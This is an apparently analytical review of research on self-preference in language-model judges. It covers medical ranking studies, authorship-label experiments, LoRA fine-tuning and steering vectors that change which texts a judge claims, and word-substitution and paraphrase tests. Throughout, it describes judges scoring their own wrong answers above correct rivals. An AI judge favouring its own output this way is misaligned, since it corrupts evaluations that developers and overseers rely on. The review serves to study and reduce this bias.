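Shared taste explains why models prefer model-written text to human text, but it is a weaker explanation when all the candidates come from models. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 questions. Judges with the same taste should have agreed on each answer's rank. Instead, each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

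Averaged over all the judges, this is the own-model premium measured in places rather than shares. An answer that moves up 1.22 places beats about 17 percentage points more of its seven rivals, compared with an upper bound of 4 points for the older models. The medical study used much newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and longer answers. But the change of rival may matter most, since a general preference for model-written text can't help one model's answer against another's.

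GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest difference, at 2.94 places. Its rate of wins over rivals implies that it ranked its own answers 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's difference was 0.97, but the other judges placed its answers second on average, so the difference could hardly have been larger. It is therefore risky to compare judges by these figures.

Each judge may still have been following its own taste. Training that makes a model write in a certain style could also make it reward that style. The effect did not depend on the five grading criteria in the prompt, because it was still 1.26 places when judges ranked a sample of the answers without them. The physicians' review of the answers is incomplete, so it is unknown whether models ranked their own answers more accurately than the other judges did.

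### What an authorship label changes

Chae and colleagues removed wording as a clue by having ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model picked 20 sentences from the same list of 200, which described possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story, and repeated this 30 times. The models' choices still differed enough that a simple classifier, which compared each set with the most similar ones, identified the model that had chosen it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

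Without two judges that discriminated poorly, self-preference averaged only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity should have produced self-preference, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. They suspect that the judges did not recognise their own sets, but they did not ask them. All the sets consisted of the same ready-made sentences, which probably removed most differences in predictability as well as the clues to authorship, so the result is consistent with either predictability or recognition as the cause of self-preference.

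Their second experiment is more informative because it changed only the label. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that the judge had rated almost equally without labels. The judge had chosen one set in each pair, and another model had chosen the other. The judge then rated each set separately, sometimes with a note calling it "your own selection" and sometimes with one crediting it to another language model. Sets scored 0.43 points higher on average when the note called them the judge's own. Who had actually chosen the set made no measurable difference (0.02 points, p = 0.69).

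All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges scored sets higher under "own" and lower under "other", and for all six the decrease was larger than the increase. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other".

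A smaller version with research proposals found a weaker effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, first rewrote all 90 proposals in a common style. The "own" label then raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% for the story sentences. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12 points. Favouritism alone would not explain the lower feasibility scores, so the label may also change what the judge expects of a proposal.

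In the medical study, by contrast, the judges' preference for their own answers fell slightly when they ranked the answers to 200 of the questions again with each model's name attached. It went from 1.24 places to 1.15 (a change of −0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.04). Only Claude Opus 5's decrease remained significant after correction for testing eight judges. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that the judges were mostly responding to style, formatting or reasoning habits rather than recognizing themselves.

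### Why the two label experiments disagree

The labels in the two studies gave the judges different information. Chae and colleagues told each judge which sets were its own. The medical judges saw eight model names, and the paper does not mention telling them which name was theirs. Models can get their own names wrong (GLM 4.5 identified itself as Claude half the time), and a judge can't use a name to favour itself unless it recognises the name as its own.

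Names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to mark itself down, although both may only have been reacting to the names. In the medical study, the other judges saw the names too. If they ranked Claude Opus 5's answers higher because of its reputation, the gap between their rankings and its own would shrink, even if Opus 5 favoured itself as much as before. This could explain why the effect fell, though the paper doesn't test it.

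Another difference is that all the medical labels were true. A true label gives no new information to a judge that has already recognised its own answer, so a judge with perfect recognition and a judge that ignores authorship would both show no change when labels were added. The blind prompt included an instruction not to work out which model had produced an answer, but the judges may have done so anyway. Still, if they had recognised only some of their answers, the names should have increased their preference for their own answers, and no judge showed a clear increase.

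A label's effect probably also depends on how much other evidence the judge has. Chae and colleagues used sets that the judge had already rated as nearly equal, on a task with no correct answer, so a label could easily change the score. A long medical answer gives the judge much more to consider. The 2024 label swap also had uneven effects, reversing GPT-4's preference on one news collection and hardly affecting it on the other.

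### Is a label a fair substitute for recognition?

Chae and colleagues see their result as consistent with a broad version of the recognition hypothesis, because the score depended on whether the judge took the set to be its own. However, like the 2024 label swap, the experiment supplies the belief about authorship and doesn't show that a judge would form it unaided. A label also makes that belief explicit and certain, which half recognising a turn of phrase would not, and it may suggest to the judge that authorship is relevant to the task.

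St. Amand and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.54 for single texts, which means that a judge attributes its own texts to itself only 8 percentage points more often than other models' texts. If each such attribution raised the score by 0.43 points, as the label did, the judge would score its own texts only about 0.03 points higher (0.08 × 0.43). For Claude Opus 4.1, with an accuracy of 0.615, the difference would be about 0.10 points. A judge can therefore react strongly to labels and still show almost no self-preference in blind scoring.

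Recognition could have more influence when the judge sees two texts side by side. In that format, Qwen 3.0 80B's accuracy is 0.784, so it identifies its own text as its own 57 percentage points more often than it does the other text. That difference would correspond to 0.24 points if the label effect were the same size. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when judges compared two answers than when they rated one, and they suggest that direct comparison makes it easier for a judge to identify its own answer. These estimates assume that a judge relies on the same judgment about authorship when it scores a text as when someone asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy on models' own answers, which is a reason to doubt this assumption, because a judge may react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it.

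## Changing the judge by fine-tuning and steering

Pombal and colleagues could not tell whether judges favoured programs because they recognised them as their own, or claimed programs as their own because they favoured them. Experimenters can test this by changing how a judge answers the authorship question, keeping the texts the same, and checking whether its quality verdicts also change. If judges claim texts only because they prefer them, changing their claims should not change their preferences.

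Fine-tuning and steering change many things in a model at once, any of which could affect its verdicts. The 2024 fine-tuning, for example, also made GPT-3.5 more confident.

### Teaching judges which text to claim

St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to answer the authorship question correctly. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns becomes W + BA, where B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Each dataset had 100 examples, 80 of them for training, and each model went through the training examples 20 times.

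Each model had seven versions. Four learned from ordinary chatbot conversations, shown as either pairs or single texts and placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier turns. The other three learned from pairs of summaries, programs or answers to safety questions.

Training also made Qwen much more accurate in formats it had not practised. Its accuracy on pairs in a user's message rose by 0.56, averaged over the three chat versions trained in another format, and its accuracy on pairs shown as its own earlier turns rose by 0.50. Llama's accuracy rose by between 0.04 and 0.13 in the four formats. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy hardly changed, by between −0.05 and +0.07.

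Transfer between kinds of task was less consistent. After training on other tasks, Llama gained 0.54 on the safety questions and 0.32 on summaries, while Qwen lost 0.28 on the safety questions and 0.17 on summaries but gained 0.33 on programming. St. Amand and colleagues conclude that the models learned general features of their text rather than shortcuts tied to one set-up. Qwen's losses suggest that it also learned some shortcuts. For example, a rule about length learned on one task would hurt Qwen on another if its answers were the longer ones in the first task and the shorter ones in the second.

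None of the training examples asked about quality, but the judges more often chose their own answer when asked which of two was better (a median rise of 0.25). They also accepted their own answers as good enough slightly more often when judging one answer at a time (0.07).

### From claiming a text to ranking it higher

To test whether this mattered in practice, St. Amand and colleagues used the trained models as judges on the 805 requests of AlpacaEval 2.0. Each judge ranked answers its own model had written before training alongside answers from the other models. After training on pairs of chat answers in a user's message, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. A gain of 0.76 is equivalent to the judge's answer overtaking one more rival on about three requests in four.

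Training on single texts had a smaller effect (0.14 and 0.37 places), and the other versions gave weaker and less consistent results. Llama ranked its own answers lower in five of seven versions. This could be noise, or Llama, the smallest model, may have trouble applying what it learned about two-way choices to ranking. The second explanation fits Llama's results in pairs, where it chose its own answer more often.

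In the most informative version of the experiment, each judge learned to claim another model's text as its own. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim text by Qwen 3.0 30B. Qwen learned to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, because it could too easily distinguish GPT-OSS 20B's text from its own. After training, each judge ranked the claimed text higher than before, by 1.14 places for GPT-OSS 20B and 0.33 for Qwen.

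| Judge | Text it learned to claim | Change in pairwise recognition | Change in pairwise preference | Places gained on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | +0.07 | +0.31 | Mostly negative |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Its own | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Its own | +0.56 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen 3.0 30B's | +0.23 | +0.52 | +1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | GPT-OSS 120B's | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

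The first two columns of numbers show how much more often the judge picked the text it had learned to claim as its own, averaged over versions trained on chat. The AlpacaEval figures come from the version trained on pairs in a user's message. The recognition column excludes that version because it was trained on exactly that task. This difference in versions may be why GPT-OSS 20B can gain 0.76 places with almost no change in the other two columns.

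### What redirected training rules out

After training, a judge starts to favour whichever author's text it has learned to claim as its own. General side effects of training, such as greater confidence or more sensitivity to differences in style, can't explain this. For each judge, the ordinary and redirected training used the same two authors and differed mainly in which author's text the correct answers labelled as the judge's own, so such side effects should have been much the same in both.

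This argument has one gap, because the comparison tracks only the text that each judge learned to claim. If both kinds of training had made GPT-OSS 20B harsher towards the remaining models' answers, its own answers and Qwen's could both have risen. It would help to know whether GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers lower after learning to claim Qwen's.

A bigger problem is that the training may have taught the judges to choose a particular style regardless of the question. St. Amand and colleagues argue that if preference depends on style alone, changing which text a judge recognizes as its own should not change which text it prefers. That is true only if the training leaves the judge's style preferences unchanged. A judge that has learned to answer with the number of the Qwen-like text might do the same when asked which text is better, without identifying that text as its own.

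Some of the results fit this explanation. The rankings shifted most when the training looked most like judging, even though recognition carried over from other formats. Two of the three versions of Qwen behind the average gain of 0.56 had trained only on the model's own earlier turns. Since no version can gain more than 1, those two must have gained at least 0.34 on average. If a judge favours text because it recognises it, the format in which it learned to recognise text shouldn't matter much, yet training on earlier turns had weaker and less consistent effects on the rankings.

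St. Amand and colleagues did not run a control that trained a judge to pick Qwen's text in answer to a question that doesn't involve the judge, such as "Which answer did Model B write?" If the judge's preference for Qwen's text rose just as much, claims of authorship would not be needed to explain the effect. This is a real possibility because, in the 2024 controls, training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary changed its answers about both authorship and quality.

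They also didn't check whether the trained judges' rankings became less accurate. If GPT-OSS 20B had been ranking Qwen's answers too low, moving them up would be an improvement.

### Training that weakens recognition

One could also run the test in reverse, by making a judge worse at recognising its own text and checking whether its self-preference falls. No published experiment appears to have done this with fine-tuning.

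*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers trained a model on 2,000 pairs of news summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and assigned the "correct" author at random. A model that gives one answer a probability of p then has an average penalty of −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.5, so the training pushes the model towards treating both answers as equally likely.

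They also found that harmful fine-tuning alone reduced recognition to about chance in nearly every combination of model and dataset. But they tested the models for misalignment, not for self-preference.

An experimenter who used these models as judges would also have to show that they could still pick the better of two answers by other models. A model that has learned to divide its probability equally between "1" and "2" may do the same when asked about quality. Its self-preference score would then be 0.5 whether or not recognition had ever influenced its judgments.

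A related experiment in *Beyond the Surface* did reduce measured self-preference. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k. These judges overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 points relative to the panel of other models, about the size of the sampling error. The models' official chat versions scored higher overall, although the paper gives two different pairs of figures for them (10.5 and 2.1 in one place, 6.1 and 7.6 in another). Two models trained on the same conversations will probably write more alike and be harder to tell apart, but they will also develop similar preferences. Either effect could explain the reduction, and Chen and colleagues report no recognition scores that could separate the two.

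### An internal direction for authorship

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, without changing its weights. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. A steering vector v is a direction in the space of such lists. Experimenters can add a positive multiple of v to the activations h, giving h + αv, to strengthen whatever the direction represents. If v has length 1, they can also remove the activations' component along v by computing h − (h·v)v, so that the model can no longer use that direction at that point.

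Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction that represents authorship in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They started with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, which the model had already attributed confidently and correctly. They asked about each text again, this time having the model choose between answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs in which it got both texts right. They computed the authorship direction as the model's average activation for its own texts minus its average for the human ones. They then subtracted a direction for words such as "Yes", "A" and "I", so that the result wouldn't simply encode a tendency to print those words.

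Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16, at the right strength, made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. The vector did not make the model more likely to say "yes" in general, since adding it at layer 16 did not affect answers to an unrelated question about people's names, though subtracting it had a modest effect. Removing the vector's direction reduced the share of texts that the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%.

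The base version of the model could not recognize its own text. When shown single texts, it scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on the four collections, while the chat version scored between 52.3% and 65.8%. Removing the direction did not change the base model's answers. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat version learned what its own text looks like during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot.

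Predictability did not explain the chat version's answers either. In the collection where models continued a human text, its own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so picking the more predictable text as its own would have been right almost every time. Yet the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the model's answers was −0.04, and no comparison gave a correlation above 0.16.

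In a further experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of a text as the model read it, not at the point where it answers. They call this "colouring" the text. When the model saw two texts, colouring could switch which one it claimed as its own. Testing the causal hypothesis would take a similar experiment, colouring one of two equally good answers and asking the judge which is better. Ackerman and Panickssery asked only about authorship.

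Even that experiment would be hard to interpret, because the vector may represent more than authorship. The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme are unpleasant or technically complex. Post-training encourages cheerful, conversational writing and discourages unpleasant writing, so a coloured text might seem better to the judge as well as more like its own. The vector also has much less influence on the model's claims about ordinary texts than the steering results suggest. The correlation between how strongly a text activated the vector and how confidently the model claimed or denied having written it was only about 0.11 to 0.14.

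### Reactions that do not reach the answer

A model's activations can contain information about authorship that its answers do not use. *Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. When shown one text at a time and asked whether they had written it, the models were right only 39% to 49% of the time on average. But the internal structure of their activations differed clearly between their own texts and other texts.

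Zhou and colleagues used this difference to correct the answers:

1. They collected activations from the model's last layer for its own texts and for another author's, and found the 64 main directions in each set.
2. For a new text, they measured how much of its activation lay along each set of directions, and attributed it to the author whose directions captured more.
3. They pushed the activation strongly towards the token for the corresponding answer, so that the model printed it.

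Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. These figures measure how well the method classifies texts, since it predicts the author and then makes the model print that prediction. They show that information about authorship is available inside the model, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model uses it when judging quality.

G. and Lindsey measured lower entropy on models' own text, which is better evidence that models react to that text without being prompted to. When G. and Lindsey steered Llama 3.1 70B along an internal direction that tracks surprise, its entropy changed accordingly.

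G. and Lindsey gave the same model open requests such as "Think of a food" and sometimes inserted the opening of its reply, for example "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone had inserted the opening. When they replaced the information the model had stored while reading the request with information from a request to describe haggis, the stored topic matched the inserted opening, and the model became much less likely to report the insertion. Across five topics, the probability of a report was originally between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the others. Storing a topic that didn't match a reply the model had written itself made it falsely report an insertion for all eight topics tested.

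G. and Lindsey also split the replacement into a component along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The first component alone had no effect on the report, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. They suggest that this could reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges favour predictable text, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability is only weakly related to which texts a model claims as its own. Both can be true if preference and claims of authorship depend on separate mechanisms.

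It is uncertain how far this applies to judges. Detecting an inserted opening depends on what the model intended to say earlier in the same conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 similarly disowned the inserted word "bread", but accepted it as intentional once experimenters also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations. A judge that reads a finished answer in a new conversation has no such earlier intention, so it must answer the authorship question in some other way.

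The fall in entropy also depends on training and on where the text appears. G. and Lindsey compared successive training stages of OLMo-3 32B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text when the text appeared as the model's own turn, but higher when it appeared in a user's message, where judges normally read answers. In user messages, entropy was lower on the model's own text than on other models' only after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers.

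If these internal reactions affect verdicts, experiments that change only a judge's answers about authorship could miss their effect. Training a judge to label its own text as someone else's might leave its self-preference unchanged because the reaction would remain.

### Steering the verdict itself

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference directly. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided which was better. The researchers discarded pairs in which swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict. They sorted the rest by whether Llama wrongly chose its own summary, rightly chose its own, or rightly chose GPT-3.5's.

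They built one kind of steering vector by subtracting the average activation for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. For the other, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary when it had wrongly chosen its own. Each kind had a blind version and a version for prompts that identified the judge's own summary. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on the panel's verdicts. The table shows the share of verdicts each method reversed, so a good method has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the other two.

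| Method | Harmful choices of own summary | Legitimate choices of own summary | Correct choices of other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, blind | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, blind | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning on the panel's verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The paper emphasises that steering reversed up to 97% of harmful choices, but the averaged vectors mostly made the judge vote for the other summary, so they reversed nearly as many legitimate choices. The blind optimised vector was more selective, but it also reversed about half of the judge's correct verdicts of both kinds. With 100 cases in each column, the blind averaged vector would correct 97 verdicts and spoil 110. The fine-tuned judge would correct 49 and spoil 19, so it is clearly the better judge,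 although the paper says steering substantially outperforms fine-tuning.

A prompt warning the judge about self-preference reversed none of the harmful choices. The paper also reports that it reversed every legitimate choice, which is hard to believe because the judge couldn't know which of its choices the panel agreed with. That figure may be the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a non-linear representation. The judge may also represent harmful and legitimate choices in much the same way, since it rates its own summary as better in both cases. If so, a vector that reduces one would also reduce the other.

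It is also doubtful that the choices classed as harmful were harmful. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with it 80.2% of the time overall but only 43.8% in the cases classed as harmful. When they had to pick one of the two summaries, they sided with Llama in more than half of those cases, so reversing those choices would make the judge agree with people less often. In later work by Roytburg, who also took part in this study, Llama 3.1 8B had little harmful self-preference left on programming or translation after the proxy baseline was applied. Much of what the vectors reversed may therefore have been ordinary error.

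Barzdukas and colleagues built their vectors from verdicts on quality and did not measure recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery built theirs from claims of authorship and did not measure preference. A more direct test of whether recognition causes self-preference would be to remove the authorship direction while the judge compares answers for quality. If recognition is the cause, the judge should choose its own inferior answers less often, and its choices between other models' answers should stay about the same.

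## Changing the text by word substitution and paraphrase

Fine-tuning and steering alter the judge, so they can affect its verdicts in unintended ways. Experimenters can avoid this by changing the text instead. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) ran a version of the paraphrasing test that Panickssery and colleagues had proposed. Replacing two words in a judge's wrong answer made the judge less likely to choose it, which fits the recognition hypothesis. But rewriting the rival's answer in the judge's style, which should have hidden authorship better, made the judge more likely to choose its own wrong answer.

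### Questions with one right answer

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 each answered 2,086 questions by picking one of four options and giving a short reason. The same five models then judged the answers. Each judge was given the passage, the question and two answers, and was asked, "Can you tell me which answer is correct?"

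Mahbub and Feng showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They also dropped pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so each remaining pair had one correct answer according to the answer key. The harmful cases are those in which the judge's own answer was wrong, and choosing it over the rival's correct answer counted as harmful self-preference.

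In a separate prompt, the judges were asked which of the two answers they had written. Across 6,669 harmful cases, claiming to have written the wrong answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63. If judges claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time, that correlation would mean the two verdicts matched in about 82% of cases.

Mahbub and Feng take the correlation as support for the recognition hypothesis, but the quality heuristic could also produce it, as in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues. This is especially likely here because the two answers in a pair always give different options, and the judge has already chosen one of those options itself.

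### Replacing two words

In the first intervention, Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, chose two words in the judge's reason and replaced them with synonyms. It had to avoid very common words and words from the question. The rival's answer stayed the same.

The five judges then recognised their own answers less often, and the drop was larger for the stronger models. The judges also accepted the correct rival more often in the harmful cases. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges. The table gives their results in percent, with harmful cases only in the first two columns of figures and overall recognition in the last two.

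| Judge | Accepts correct rival, original | Accepts correct rival, two words replaced | Recognises own answer, original | Recognises own answer, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

As predicted, word substitution reduced recognition and improved verdicts for every judge, but the sizes of the two effects don't match. Mistral almost never identified its own answers, so it had little recognition to lose, yet its verdicts improved the most. Before the substitution, it chose its own wrong answer about as often as GPT-OSS 20B did, although GPT-OSS 20B recognised its answers far more often. Four judges are too few to establish a pattern, but there is no sign among these four that the verdicts improved because recognition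 fell.

Part of the improvement could also come from dropping verdicts that depend on the order of the answers. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer in 72 of 100 harmful cases and the rival's correct answer in the other 28. If the word substitutions make 12 of the 72 verdicts depend on the order, and the experimenters drop those 12, the judge's accuracy rises from 28% to 28/88, or 32%, even though it still chooses the correct answer in only 28 cases.

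### Lost recognition or lost quality?

A clumsy synonym can make an answer worse, which would justify a judge in choosing it less often. Mahbub and Feng checked for this by showing the same pairs, with the same altered words, to judges that had written neither answer. If the new words had damaged the answers, these judges should also have chosen them less often. Their choices changed much less than those of the judges that had written the altered answers.

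People saw no difference in quality either. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, without telling them which was which. Five annotators judged each pair, making 2,500 comparisons, and neither version won significantly more often. The sampling error is between 1 and 2 percentage points, depending on how much the annotators agreed, so only a small general loss of quality could have gone undetected.

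Together, these checks make lost quality an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out predictability. A small edit usually raises a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it than for other models. Some detectors of machine-written text rely on this effect, which is why Mahbub and Feng chose small edits. Replacing two words would therefore make an answer less predictable mainly to the model that wrote it. A judge that favours predictable text would react more strongly to edits in its own answers than in other models' answers, even if it had no information about who wrote them. Measuring each judge's perplexity before and after the edit would help separate the effect of predictability from that of self-recognition.

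### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer while keeping the meaning, so that both answers looked like the judge's work. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. A full rewrite should remove more clues to authorship than changing two words, so recognition should have fallen towards chance and harmful self-preference should have fallen with it.

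The table uses an invented question to show what the judge sees in each condition. The question is why a ship in a story turns back. The judge picked option B, which is wrong, and its rival picked option C, which is right. The last row shows a further test, described below.

| Condition | Answer with option B (wrong) | Answer with option C (right) | Effect in harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The captain reverses course because he wants to rescue the stranded navigator. | Not enough fuel was left for the colony, so going home was the only choice. | Starting point |
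| Two words replaced | The captain reverses course because he wants to save the marooned navigator. | Unchanged | Judges accept C more often |
| Rival paraphrased by the judge | Original wording | The captain reverses course because he lacks the fuel to reach the colony. | Judges accept C less often |
| Reasons swapped | Somebody had to fetch the navigator, so going home was the only choice. | The captain reverses course because the fuel will not last to the colony. | Three larger judges accept C more often, two smaller ones less often |

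Mahbub and Feng attribute the reversal to the content of the answers. The two answers in the third row read alike and differ only in what they assert, so the judge chooses the one it considers correct. That is probably option B, which it chose when it answered the question itself. They conclude that recognition and preference can depend on style or on what they call shared belief, and that they depend on shared belief when style no longer distinguishes the answers.

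This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits both interventions: judges may just prefer unedited answers. Judges became less likely to choose their own answer after the experimenters swapped in synonyms, and less likely to choose the rival's answer after the judge itself paraphrased it. The third-party comparison and the human check count against this explanation for synonyms, but Mahbub and Feng describe no equivalent checks for the paraphrases. A full paraphrase can damage an answer more than two synonyms can, especially if the model writing it rates the answer as wrong. It may drop the detail from the passage that made the argument convincing. Showing the paraphrases to judges that had written neither answer would settle this.

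### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng tested whether style or belief has more influence on a judge's choice. They had the judge write a reason for the option its rival had picked, and the rival write one for the option the judge had picked. The judge then chose between its original pick, explained by the rival, and the option it had rejected, explained in its own words.

The three larger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option they had previously rejected. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognise their own writing and favour it even over their original choice. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate, which Mahbub and Feng attribute to shared belief, reinforced by the rival's reasoning.

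But both results would also follow if judges prefer better arguments, without recognising their own writing. A strong model probably writes a more persuasive reason for the correct option than its rival did, so the strong judge changes its mind. A weak judge becomes more confident in its own mistaken option because the model defending it is often stronger. As with the paraphrases, testing judges that had written neither text could show how much of the effect comes from the arguments themselves.

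### Is agreement a form of recognition?

A judge can use any clue that works to recognize its own answers, including whether it agrees with them. If it answers the question again and identifies the answer with the matching option as its own, it will usually be right. A person could identify their own unsigned exam paper in the same way, by noticing that it contains the answers they would give.

The causal hypothesis also requires that recognition produce the preference. When the judge uses agreement as a clue to authorship, its belief about the question produces both the preference and the claim of authorship, and the preference would remain even if nobody asked about authorship. "Agreement" is a better term for this than "recognition at a semantic level", which makes the hypothesis sound confirmed even though recognition doesn't cause the preference here.

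If a judge that chose option B favours answers it agrees with, it should favour another model's answer of B as much as its own. On other tasks, all but three of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested did so. Mahbub and Feng could have made a similar comparison with the pairs they discarded, in which both models picked the same option. The judge agrees equally with both answers in such a pair, so only the reasons given can reveal which model wrote each one.

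Roytburg and colleagues also applied their proxy baseline to three of the five judges on QuALITY. Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than other models' wrong answers, and Llama 3.1 8B gave its own 7.6 points less. Llama 4 Scout gave its own 6.5 points more. The effect therefore disappeared in the two small judges, but Mahbub and Feng had seen no distinctive harmful self-preference in those either. Results for the other two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, would have been more informative.

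### Can blinding remove a preference for one's own beliefs?

Blinding hides who wrote an answer, but it can't remove the judge's belief about the question, which the judge needs to do its job. An examiner who thinks that the ship turned back for the navigator will mark the fuel answer wrong whether or not the paper is signed. Mahbub and Feng accept this, writing that eliminating self-preference completely would mean separating the judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying instead to keep judges from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

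Evidence from outside the judge helps against a mistaken belief. This can be an answer key, a test run, or a verdict from a model that makes different mistakes. Hiding the author more thoroughly doesn't help with such a belief, and the paraphrase experiment suggests that it may do harm by removing other reasons to choose the rival's answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* includes a test of whether self-preference changes with the length of anonymous text. Eight models each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, then ranked the consultations after seeing two, four, six or eight turns. Judges placed their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, with no clear difference between the lengths (p = 0.17). Eight turns include four times as many doctor turns as two turns do, and so offer more clues to style. If judges relied on accumulating these clues, their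 self-preference should have grown with length, unless the first turn already revealed the author.

### Rewriting both answers

Editing only one of the two answers makes the comparison uneven. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers to AlpacaEval requests in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel that supplied the reference verdicts, which left two models. The table shows by how many percentage points each judge overrated its own answers relative to the panel.

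| Judge | Rival | Style | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The sampling error is again about 2 points, so only the reduction for Llama 3.1 8B is clearly larger than the noise. The changes for the two large judges are too small to interpret, although the reductions look substantial in percent.

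Even that change may have little to do with style, because guessing could produce the same figures. A judge that guesses picks its own answers half the time. If those answers deserve to win 31.3% of the time, it overrates them by 18.7 percentage points, and if rewriting by a stronger model raises the deserved win rate to 42.8%, it overrates them by 7.2. DeepSeek-V3 could easily have narrowed the gap between an 8-billion-parameter base model and a much larger one by tidying up both sets of answers. To check that the content had survived, Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of Llama 3.1 70B's answers before and after rewriting and found that they overlapped. Such a plot shows that the topics stayed the same, but it is too coarse to detect a change in quality.

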